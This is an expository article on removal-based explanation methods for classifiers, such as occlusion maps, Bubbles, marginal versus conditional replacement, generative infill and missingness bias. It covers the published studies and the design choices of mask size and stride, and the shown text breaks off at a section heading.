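# Explaining a classifier by hiding parts of its input

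## Hiding part of an input and watching the prediction

Removal-based explanation is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model relies on. An experimenter hides part of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the prediction changes. The methods work on text, video and software code, but most of the research is on classifiers of photographs.

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns one number per class, usually a probability, such as 0.90 for goldfinch and 0.04 for canary. The number for the class under study is the *score*.

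A classifier can score well for bad reasons. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, describe a classifier that recognised horses in a standard photo collection with unusual precision. It had learned to detect a copyright tag that appeared on some of the horse pictures, and it would call a car a horse if the tag was added to the car's photograph. Accuracy on that collection could not reveal the problem, because the test pictures carried the tag as well, but covering the tag would reveal it.

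A *mask* is a grid or list of the same shape as the input, with a 1 where the input stays visible and a 0 where it is hidden. Some methods also allow values in between. An *attribution* assigns each part of the input a number for its importance to the prediction.

### The sliding grey square

The standard example comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They had trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and wanted to know whether it located the object in a picture or went by the surroundings. Their test is easy to describe:

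1. Run the network on the whole photograph and note the score of the correct class.
2. Cover one patch with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Enter the new score in a map, at the place where the square sat.
4. Move the square and repeat until it has visited every position.

The usual way to turn the result into an attribution is a subtraction:

attribution of a patch = score of the full input − score with the patch hidden

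Let *f* be the score, *x* the input, *m* the mask and *r* whatever fills the hidden places. The altered input is *m·x* + (1 − *m*)·*r*, computed element by element, and the attribution is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*m·x* + (1 − *m*)·*r*). Zeiler and Fergus plotted only the score of the altered input. Subtracting that score from *f*(*x*) reverses the map's sign and shifts it by a constant, so both maps contain the same information.

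An invented example uses a photograph of a goldfinch on a branch, divided into four regions. When all four regions are visible, the network gives "goldfinch" a score of 0.90.

| Hidden region | Mask (head, wing, branch, sky) | Score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Wing | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Branch | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Sky | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.93 | −0.03 |

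The head matters most and the branch hardly at all. The sky has a negative attribution because the network's score for goldfinch rises slightly when the sky is hidden. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper about a different kind of heat map, suggests that such regions may contain evidence for a competing class. The four attributions add up to 0.74, not the original score of 0.90, because attributions calculated by subtraction don't have to add up to the score.

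The user chooses the size of the square, and that choice changes the map. The same appendix compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and describes 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth. That is a judgement about how the map looks, not whether it is correct. The procedure is also slow. Fleuret points out in the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input* that it takes one run of the network per position of the square, and ideally there would be as many positions as pixels. For the 224-by-224 images that Zeiler and Fergus used, that means 50,176 runs per image.

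Zeiler and Fergus printed three examples. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face, and the most probable label becomes "tennis ball". In a picture labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responds to the lettering on the car, but the score depends most on the wheel. In the third picture, which shows people and an Afghan hound, the strongest feature responds to faces, but the score depends on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects. Three pictures are weak evidence for a general claim about the network, but they show that mapping the score as the square moves can correct a guess based on the network's internal features.

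The subtraction is still in everyday use. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applies it to concepts that a user names in words. To measure how much a classifier relies on smiling when it labels a face "male", the program finds smiling faces, hides the mouth region in each, and subtracts the probability of "male" after hiding from the probability before.

### Bubbles

Psychologists had tried a similar method on people a decade earlier. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, wanted to know what visual information people use to recognise a face, which people cannot report themselves. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, describe the procedure in detail. Forty-five students learned ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group then named the face, another said whether it was male or female,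 and a third said whether it was expressive. On every trial, a grey mask covered the face except for randomly placed, soft-edged windows called "bubbles". The experimenters adjusted the number of bubbles until people answered correctly 75% of the time. Naming took 33 bubbles on average, telling male from female took 20, and judging expression took 15.

For each spot on the face, the experimenters divided the number of correct trials on which that spot was visible by the total number of trials on which it was visible. A spot that makes no difference scores 0.75, and a useful one scores higher. The eyes, mouth and chin stood out when subjects named the face, while the mouth but not the eyes mattered when they judged its expression. The method also works with subjects that can't understand instructions. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used it on pigeons and found that the birds relied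 on some of the same features as people.

Unlike the grey square, Bubbles hides nearly all of the image at once and scores each spot by averaging over many random masks.

### Three choices

By 2020 there were dozens of methods of this kind, often with little in common on the surface. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, sort 26 of them by three choices. ("Feature" is the general word for a part of the input, whether a pixel or a patient's age.)

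- How does the method remove features? It may set them to a default value, for instance, or average over many values they could have had.
- What behaviour of the model does it explain? This may be the probability of a class, or the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is.
- How does it summarise each feature's influence? It may remove features one at a time, or compute the Shapley value, a feature's average effect on the score when features are revealed in every possible order.

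Covert and colleagues classify the grey-square method by three choices: it replaces the hidden part with zeros, tracks the prediction, and removes one feature at a time. (Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average image from every input, so zero is roughly a mid-grey.) Changing any one of these choices gives another published method. PredDiff averages over plausible values instead of inserting zeros. CXPlain keeps the zeros but tracks the loss. RISE keeps the zeros and the prediction, but credits each part with the average score over the masks that leave it visible. This is essentially the division used in the Bubbles experiments, with a network in place of the student.

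The sorting is useful because the choices are largely independent. In the longer version of the paper, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the same three researchers combine the choices freely and get more than 60 new methods. Two heat maps of the same prediction can therefore differ without either being wrong, since they may measure different things.

Several works are called "hide and seek", so the three choices distinguish them better than the name does. Tagaris and Stafylopatis (2020), in *Hide-and-Seek*, train one network to hide parts of the input and another to classify what is left. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, also train such a pair and credit the name to Tagaris and Stafylopatis. Tokas and colleagues use the subtraction described above. Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, use hiding to train a network, not to explain its predictions. They hide random patches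 during training so that the network learns to locate whole objects and not just their most distinctive parts, and they show it complete images afterwards.

### From a falling score to a reason

Covert and colleagues trace the intuition behind hiding parts of an input to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases agree in everything except one circumstance and their outcomes differ, that circumstance is responsible for the difference. The goldfinch image with and without the head hidden is supposed to be such a pair. The score fell by 0.55 when the head was hidden, so by this reasoning the network relies on the head.

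That the score fell by 0.55 is simply a fact about what the network does with two inputs. The "so" needs four premises:

1. Hiding the head removes the information in the head and does nothing else.
2. The network treats the altered picture as it treats ordinary ones.
3. The change belongs to the head, and not to the head in combination with other parts.
4. The head means to the network what it means to the person reading the map.

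*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), states that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and traces many familiar failures of attribution to unstated assumptions.

A grey square may remove too little, since much about the head can still be inferred from the yellow wing and the line of the neck. It may also add something, because a square has edges and a colour of its own, and much of the argument over what to put in the hidden place is about this. Ellinson and colleagues describe an extreme case, a café whose profit depends on the temperature in a way that changes at 20 degrees. A network that predicts the profit, trained jointly with one that decides what to hide, can learn to treat a zero in the temperature slot as "warm day". Its prediction then still reflects whether the day is warm, even though the temperature is hidden. The case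 shows that a blank can carry information, but it does not apply directly to the grey square, because a classifier trained without a hiding network has had no occasion to learn such a code.

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on crops and mirror images of ordinary photographs, so part of any drop may come from the unfamiliar grey block rather than the missing face. Singh and Lee faced the reverse mismatch, since their network trains on pictures with holes and is later given whole ones. They calculated that its first layer would respond differently to the two kinds of picture unless the holes were filled with the average colour of the training set, and this choice proved crucial in their experiments.

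People may also react to the holes. In *Troubles with bubbles* (2004), Murray and Gold argue that someone who sees only fragments will often do the task differently. Gosselin and Schyns had already tested for this and found that people recognised faces about as well from the "useful" regions alone as from the whole face, and much worse from the rest. Murray and Gold reply that the test had equalised total contrast, which made the useful regions stand out more strongly when shown alone. They also ran their own test with Kanizsa squares, in which four notched discs create the illusion of a square. Earlier work with the whole figure visible under noise had found that people judge its shape by entire sides, including the illusory edges. The illusion should weaken when the figure is seen only through bubbles, and Murray and Gold report that their three observers' strategies changed drastically.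 Gosselin and Schyns responded, but Murray and Gold were not persuaded, as they explain in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004). Their experiment shows that people don't always use the same strategy when they see only fragments, but it hardly settles the matter for faces, because an illusion that depends on seeing the whole figure is about the hardest case one could pick.

Scoring parts one at a time misleads when one part can substitute for another. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of two goldfinches a score of 0.94. The score falls to 0.93 with the left bird hidden, 0.92 with the right bird hidden, and 0.06 with both hidden. Subtraction credits the birds with only 0.01 and 0.02, so a reader of the map would conclude that the network barely uses them. Bubbles can make the opposite error. Murray and Gold point out that a person who normally relies on one of several redundant features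 has to use whichever one is visible, so the final image marks them all as important. Testing every combination of hidden parts would resolve the question, but Ivanovs and colleagues note that this is computationally infeasible. Four regions allow only 16 masks, but a 16-by-16 grid of patches allows more than 10^77.

The last premise is the easiest to overlook, because the map looks like an answer. The map only marks a place, and the person looking at it supplies the word "head". The network may be responding to a patch of yellow beside a patch of black, in which case it would respond just as well to the same colours on a scarf. Choosing the word before hiding anything does not remove this problem. When Tokas and colleagues hide the mouth and attribute the change in prediction to smiling, they also hide any lipstick or moustache, which could easily matter more than the smile to a classifier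 that sorts faces into male and female.

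## What is put in place of the hidden part

The goldfinch argument depends on two assumptions: that hiding the head only removes the information in it, and that the network processes the altered picture as it does ordinary ones. Whether they hold depends on the replacement value, which is whatever fills the hidden place. As Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the place can't be left empty because the usual image classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs a complete grid of numbers.

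Each of the main replacements rests on an assumption of its own:

| Replacement | What fills the hidden place | What the experimenter assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Black, grey or an average colour | The colour means nothing to the network |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the hidden part | The information was in the fine detail |
| Noise | Random values | Random texture means nothing to the network |
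| Marginal draw | The same part of another example, picked at random | The network gives sensible answers on mixtures |
| Conditional draw | A value that fits the visible part | Somebody knows which values fit |
| Generated infill | Content that a generative model paints to fit the visible part | The generator knows what could be there |
| Dropping | Nothing | The network can run on an incomplete input |

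### Colours, blur and noise

The simplest replacement is a constant colour. Black became popular on the reasoning that inputs near zero have little effect on a simple model. Jain and colleagues object that black is an arbitrary choice if the network adds constants in its layers, as most networks do, or if only part of the picture is black.

A constant colour can also hide too little. For example, a black square over a crow changes hardly anything. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing a fill colour, including plain black, the average of the hidden segment and the average of its neighbours. They used LIME, a method that switches off random groups of segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. On a photograph of a sticking plaster, none of the eight rules ranked the plaster as the most important segment, although the network's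 sensitivity to small pixel changes suggested that the plaster mattered. They give two reasons why fixed colours fail. The colour may resemble what it covers, and the outline of the segment may reveal its content, which no choice of colour can prevent.

Blur has a more basic defect. Covert and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully remove anything, because the blurred patch still depends on the pixels it replaces, and a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible. Noise erases the content and doesn't give a network a fixed value that it could learn as a code, as the café network learned zero, but it adds a grain that photographs rarely have.

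### Values from other examples

A marginal draw takes the replacement from real data. To hide the goldfinch's head, the experimenter pastes in the same region of another photograph, repeats this with several photographs and averages the scores. Each pasted value is realistic on its own, but its combination with the visible parts may not be. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census records, where a person whose visible marital status is "never married" can receive the relationship "husband".

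A marginal draw usually takes all the hidden features from one other person, so they at least fit each other. Some methods break even those connections. Covert and colleagues list methods that draw each hidden feature separately, and one that picks uniformly from the feature's whole range, so rare values are as likely as common ones.

A conditional draw avoids impossible combinations by picking only values that fit what is still visible. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, brought this to image classifiers by extending an older method called prediction difference analysis. In principle the score with part *i* hidden is an average over everything that part could have been:

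*p*(*c* | *x* without *i*) = Σ *p*(*xᵢ* | *x* without *i*) · *p*(*c* | *x* without *i*, *xᵢ*)

Here *c* is the class, and the sum runs over all possible values of *xᵢ*. The first factor is the probability of a value given the rest of the picture, and the second is the network's score with that value filled in. The older method replaced the first factor by *p*(*xᵢ*), the overall frequency of the value, which makes it a marginal draw. Nobody can compute the exact factor for a photograph either. Zintgraf and colleagues approximated it by assuming that a patch depends mostly on its immediate surroundings:

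1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the 14-by-14 square around it.
2. Draw ten new versions of the patch from a bell-shaped (multivariate normal) distribution, given the pixels in the surrounding rim.
3. Run the network on each version and average the scores.
4. Compare the average with the original score, then move on by one pixel and average the results wherever patches overlap.

The comparison uses the *weight of evidence*, the difference between the base-2 logarithms of the odds before and after hiding part of the input. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so when the goldfinch's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, its odds fall from 9 to 0.54, a change of about 4.1 bits. The measure clearly shows a drop from 0.999 to 0.99, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.009.

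The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Zintgraf and colleagues report that conditional draws gave maps more concentrated on the object than marginal draws did. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal draws had marked pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They compared the maps by eye on selected images, and a more concentrated map isn't necessarily more accurate. One drawback they state is that, with conditional draws, a pixel counts only if it matters to the class *and* is hard to predict from the pixels around it.

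### When one input copies another

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the drawback with a small example. A model has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the data, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. The model ignores *x*₂ and outputs *x*₁. Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1.

| Visible inputs | Average output, marginal draws | Average output, conditional draws |
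|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns differ only in the row where *x*₁ is hidden and *x*₂ is visible. A marginal draw for *x*₁ is 0 half the time, so the average output falls to 0.5. A conditional draw must match the visible copy, *x*₂, so it is always 1 and the output does not change.

With marginal draws, subtraction gives *x*₁ an attribution of 0.5 and *x*₂ an attribution of 0. With conditional draws, it gives both inputs 0, even though the model uses *x*₁. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs become visible, are also 0.5 and 0 with marginal draws. With conditional draws, they also fail to single out *x*₁, because each input receives 0.25 and half the total attribution goes to *x*₂, which the model never uses.

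### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal draws are right. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the world. To measure a cause, one sets it by hand and leaves everything else as it would have been, which amounts to a marginal draw for the hidden inputs. They directed the argument at SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values. Its designers had defined hiding by conditional draws and computed marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal draws were correct and should have been the definition.

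Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), by contrast, object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal draws run a model on inputs unlike anything it has trained on, where its output may be meaningless. (The "data manifold" is the region of realistic inputs.) They built a test with a known answer, using records with 20 features. All the features of a normal record varied around the same value, either 0 or 1, while the first five features of an abnormal record varied around the opposite value from the rest. A detector separated the two kinds perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest Shapley values. Explanations from marginal draws failed this test for a quarter of the abnormal records when the features had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Explanations from conditional draws failed far less often.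 The marginal draws failed because they mix records, and mixing two normal records can produce an abnormal one.

This is a serious problem for marginal draws, although a defender could reply that the detector does respond to the other 15 features in those mixtures. Frye and colleagues based their correct answer on how they generated the data, not on how the detector works.

In their census experiment, they trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then a second network that made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the records. With marginal draws, the second network's Shapley value for sex was zero, whereas conditional draws gave the two networks similar explanations. The zero is accurate only as a description of how the second network responds to the entry for sex. An auditor would be wrong to read it as "no bias", because other entries reveal a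 person's sex and the predictions are nearly the same as the first network's.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional draws depends on the purpose of the explanation. An applicant refused a loan by a bank wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model, so marginal draws, which are true to that model, are suitable. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares about the disease and little about the particular model, so conditional draws, which are true to the data, serve better.

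Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on loans and on genes. For the loans, they let applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average one at a time, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was almost guaranteed for a linear model like theirs, because the marginal Shapley value of a feature is β(*x* − μ), its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output changes when the feature goes back to the average. The gene test is more informative. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 because they give some credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.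 Switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped, without any conditional draws.

I don't think the two sides disagree about the facts of any of these cases.

They disagree about whether a model relying on something means that the model reads the input, which marginal draws test, or that the prediction reflects the information, which conditional draws test. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, which the pixels of a photograph never are. In favor of conditional draws, Covert and colleagues add that no other way of removing a feature fits the rules of probability. This matters to someone who reads the masked score as the model's best guess from partial information, but Janzing and colleagues do not read it that way.

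Practice is just as divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP tools default to marginal draws. One reason for the marginal default is that the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated. *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that excludes unrealistic combinations, but its result depends on a second classifier to identify the realistic ones. Cruder methods may also be easier for people to follow. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest the explanations that drew every hidden feature separately, the variant that produces the most impossible inputs.

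### Painting in what could have been there

For photographs, the closest thing to a conditional draw is to fill in the missing region with a generative model. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduces FIDO, a method that searches for a small region that preserves the prediction when a generative model regenerates the rest of the image.

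They first tested whether the classifier performs better when a generator fills in the missing regions. They removed random pixels from 1,000 images, which should leave the object recognisable, and filled the gaps in six ways. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with the two strongest generators than with an average colour, blur or noise. This result supports the assumption that the network processes the altered picture like an ordinary one, at least when the gaps are scattered.

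They then compared the maps on 50,000 images, using two measures for which lower is better. To compute the saliency metric, they cropped each image to the tightest box around the marked pixels. The score is low when the box is small and the classifier still recognises the crop. The localisation error is the share of images in which the box does not match the one a person drew around the object.

| Replacement | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
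|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Weaker generator | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Strongest generator | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| No method, a box in the centre | 0.414 | 46.9% |

The strongest generator scores clearly best on the first measure but worst on the second, below even a box placed without using the picture. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps mark compact evidence and sometimes context, such as the net around a fish, so the maps shouldn't be expected to outline whole objects. That is reasonable, because a box drawn by a person shows where the object is, not what the classifier uses. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can only be as good as its generator.

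A better generator may recreate what was hidden. Given a yellow wing and the line of a neck, it may well fill in another goldfinch head, and the score will barely change. Lindl and colleagues saw this happen when they replaced LIME's flat colours with LaMa, a fast infill model. They hid a segment containing three rose hips in a photograph, but the segment's border didn't quite follow the fruit, so a few coloured pixels remained visible. LaMa rebuilt the hips from these pixels, and the classifier's confidence stayed high.

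Their remedy is to widen every mask by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, the traces disappeared, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. Strictly speaking, LaMa's first fill was not a mistake, because rose hips fitted the edge pixels that were still visible, just as a 1 fitted the visible copy of *x*₁. The wider mask hides those edge pixels too, so the drop in confidence is the effect of hiding both the segment and its border.

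The measured gains are modest. On 100 images, the average saliency metric (lower is better) was −1.63 for ordinary LIME, −1.77 for LaMa without widening and −1.82 for LaMa with three pixels of widening. Widening by eight pixels, which had removed the rose hips, gave −1.69, worse than no widening. These differences are small compared with the variation between images. Repeated runs with LaMa also agreed slightly less often than with ordinary LIME, and an explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

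Lindl and colleagues also measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal responses to real and altered pictures. LaMa scored 6.7 and flat colours scored 30.5, where lower is better. An older generator scored 56.5, so painted content can be less realistic than a plain patch by this measure. Even a low score should be read with caution, because a model that rebuilt the hidden object perfectly would score best.

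### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues measured how a poor replacement affects predictions. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, above all maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. These labels fit the pattern of black squares fairly well. Once a quarter of the picture was hidden, most predictions had little to do with its content. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were hidden first.

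They call this *missingness bias*, a systematic shift in predictions that comes from the look of the masked input and not from the information removed. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the usual formula. Let *p_c* be the share of unmasked inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q_c* the share of masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

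bias = Σ *q_c* · log(*q_c* / *p_c*), summed over all classes

The bias is zero when masking leaves the share of predictions in each class unchanged. If a model divides scans evenly between "tumour" and "healthy", but classifies 90% of them as healthy after masking, the bias is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The formula misses errors in opposite directions that cancel out. It may also count legitimate changes as bias, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the mask covers the tumour.

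The bias damages explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, and the lists of important regions agreed barely more than random lists would. Hiding the top-ranked regions changed the prediction about as fast as hiding random ones.

Their solution was to put nothing in the hidden place. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set of *tokens*, each labelled with its position, so the experimenter can leave some tokens out. With dropped tokens, the predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when they changed, they usually moved to something related to the picture. LIME's rankings now did better than random ones. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out also removed much of the bias, but that produces a different network from the one that needed explaining. (Retraining on masked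 data also serves as a test of explanations.)

Sridhar and colleagues ask whether such heavy repairs are necessary. Their opening example is a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumour". When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when they left the central patches uncovered, where tumours are most likely, so the loss of real evidence can't explain all of the shift.

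Their method, MCal, leaves the network alone and corrects its outputs. Let *z* be the list of raw class scores, before the network turns them into probabilities. MCal replaces it with

*R*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*

where *W* is a square table of numbers and *b* a list, one row and one entry per class. With four classes, that makes 20 numbers to fit. The fitting procedure compares pairs of inputs, one masked and one whole, and adjusts *W* and *b* until the corrected output on the masked input matches the class that the network gave to the whole one.

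The fitting problem is *convex*, so any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum. Because the network is frozen, *z* is fixed for each masked input, and *Wz* + *b* is linear in the entries of *W* and *b*. The error measure, cross-entropy, is a convex function of the corrected scores. A convex function of linear functions is convex, and so is an average of convex functions. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of features hidden, since the bias grows with the amount of masking.

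They tested MCal on eight medical data sets: three of images with black patches, two of exam questions with words replaced by a placeholder, and three tables with averages filled in. They report that it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. On the tables, retraining left a bias between 0.0056 and 0.0066, while MCal reduced it to 0.00002 on one of them. On the brain scans, retraining did best, leaving a bias of 0.00067. Models built or adapted to run on incomplete inputs were less dependable. A transformer adapted to ignore hidden patches, following Jain and colleagues, had a bias of 0.15 on one image set, while retraining left at most 0.027 on any of the three. On two of the tables, a model with built-in support for missing values showed more bias when it used that support.

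MCal's advantage over retraining comes partly from using a separate correction for each masking level, since a single correction usually did worse than retraining. The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker than the evidence that it reduces bias. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the original score after correction. But MCal is trained to keep the original prediction on masked inputs, so this improvement may have little to do with a better ranking.

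The method needs the raw scores for both whole and masked inputs, which commercial models don't always provide. It can overfit when there are many classes, because 1,000 classes require fitting about a million numbers. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear correction may not be enough for every kind of model. The correction also addresses only accidental bias, and a developer can deliberately build a model that behaves differently on masked inputs than on ordinary ones.

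## Which parts are hidden: pixels, patches, segments, words and concepts

Adding eight pixels to the mask changed whether LaMa could rebuild the rose hips, so the outline of the hidden part matters as well as what replaces it. The experimenter usually chooses that outline before running the network, and the map can't show detail finer than the hidden parts.

### Pixels and patches

The smallest unit that can be hidden is a single pixel. Hiding one pixel of a 224-by-224 photograph removes 1/50,176 of the image, and the neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour, so the score hardly changes. A map of these changes can be close to zero everywhere, even if the network depends heavily on the object the pixels form.

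Small patches have the same problem. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, put a tennis ball on a black 224-by-224 background, once 19 pixels wide and once 84. They slid squares of five sizes, from 5 to 53 pixels wide, over both pictures. On the large ball, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps because they covered too little of the ball to change the score much. On the small ball, the marked area grew with the square and became much larger than the ball. This happens because a square of width *p*, moved along one line, touches a ball of width *b* at *b* + *p* − 1 positions. A 53-pixel square can therefore lower the score over a stretch of 71 pixels when the ball is 19 pixels wide.

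The square should therefore be about as large as whatever the network uses, but the experimenter doesn't yet know what that is. A square that is too large may also cover several things at once. If it hides both the goldfinch's head and a berry beside it, the map can't show how much each contributed to the drop in score.

Patch size matters less for some pictures. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), a study of networks that analyse faces, compares patch sizes on a single face and reports that larger patches made the map fuzzier but left its general pattern unchanged.

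### Stride and the number of runs

The *stride* is the distance that the square moves between one run and the next. On a line of *N* pixels, a window of width *w* with stride *v* has

*T* = ⌊(*N* − *w*)/*v*⌋ + 1

positions, where the brackets mean rounding down. A square sliding over a square picture has *T*² positions, and each needs one run of the network. For a 224-by-224 picture, this gives:

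| Width of square | Stride | Positions per side | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 224 | 50,176 |
| 35 | 1 | 190 | 36,100 |
| 35 | 5 | 38 | 1,444 |
| 35 | 35 | 6 | 36 |
| 16 | 16 | 14 | 196 |

The number of classifier runs depends mostly on the stride. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, while going from single pixels to the 35-pixel square favoured in *Grad-CAM* reduces it only slightly if the stride stays at 1. Small squares still tend to need many runs, because a stride wider than the square leaves gaps in the map.

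Larger inputs make this worse. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review methods for microscope slides with billions of pixels. They estimate that methods using random masks need thousands of runs per slide.

Skipping the parts of the picture that seem irrelevant reduces how many times the network has to run. *XAI-CLIP* (Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that outlines organs in medical scans. A second model, trained on medical pictures and text, marks the region that contains organs. The program then slides a 64-pixel square across the picture in steps of 32 pixels, but runs the network only where the square touches the marked region. This cut the time per image from 401 to 151 seconds on one computer and from 308.5 to 94.4 seconds on another.

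The source of the saving is less clear. Alzubaidi and colleagues write that they test between 500 and 2,000 squares instead of about 10,000, but a 512-by-512 scan has only 225 positions at these settings. The computation they report fell by just 13%.

Region-guided masking also assumes that the evidence is inside the marked region and can't find anything outside it, so it would have missed the copyright tag on the horse pictures. When Alzubaidi and colleagues tried RISE in the same study, importance was lowest inside the organs and rose towards the surrounding tissue. They suggest that the network relies heavily on the boundaries and surroundings of organs. Masking can miss this kind of evidence if it skips the surroundings.

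### Windows on a signal

In a signal, such as a voltage or a brain recording, a patch is a stretch of time. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) explains a network that recognises 15 types of disturbance in the mains voltage. Each recording has 640 samples and covers ten cycles of the alternating current. The window is 64 samples long, exactly one cycle, and the stride is 8. This gives (640 − 64)/8 + 1 = 73 positions, so one explanation takes 74 runs, including the run on the original. Each sample's score is the average drop over all windows that covered it.

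A full cycle is a sensible unit to hide in a voltage signal, but it is too long for brief events. The researchers generated the signals themselves, so they knew where each disturbance was and could measure the share of the attribution that fell inside it. That share was 0.617 for oscillatory transients, but 0.034 for notches, 0.031 for spikes and 0.010 for impulsive transients, even though the network classified over 99% of the test signals correctly.

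We can learn little about the network from these low shares. Suppose a recording contains one event, a single sample long and well away from the ends, and only windows covering it lower the score. The method spreads each window's drop evenly over its 64 samples, so the event receives 1/64 of the attribution, or about 0.016, which is the highest share any network could achieve with this window.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi kept the window and stride fixed, so their results don't show whether other settings would have worked better. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of detecting depression from brain recordings, used windows of 50 samples with a stride of 25. Its argument about window length is the same as in the tennis ball example: a window that is too long blurs local patterns, and one that is too short barely disturbs a pattern spread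 over time. Overlapping the windows by half makes the map smoother.

An experimenter can also cut the signal into pieces and hide them whole instead of sliding a window. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared cuts at equal intervals with seven algorithms that look for points where the signal changes its behaviour, using five data sets and four classifiers. Equal pieces usually did as well or better, and the number of pieces mattered more than the algorithm. The comparison doesn't include pieces based on what separates the classes. *ShapeX* (2025) uses such pieces. It learns characteristic shapes during training and treats the stretches that match them as its units.

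Pieces of unequal length need a correction when the map shows a value for each point in time. Suppose a piece of 100 samples has an attribution of 0.6 and a piece of 10 samples has 0.3. Copying these values to every sample makes the long piece look twice as important at each moment. Dividing them by length gives 0.006 and 0.03 per sample, which reverses the order. Papadeas and colleagues found that this division improved the explanations' test scores in most cases, especially when the pieces were very uneven.

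### Segments that follow edges

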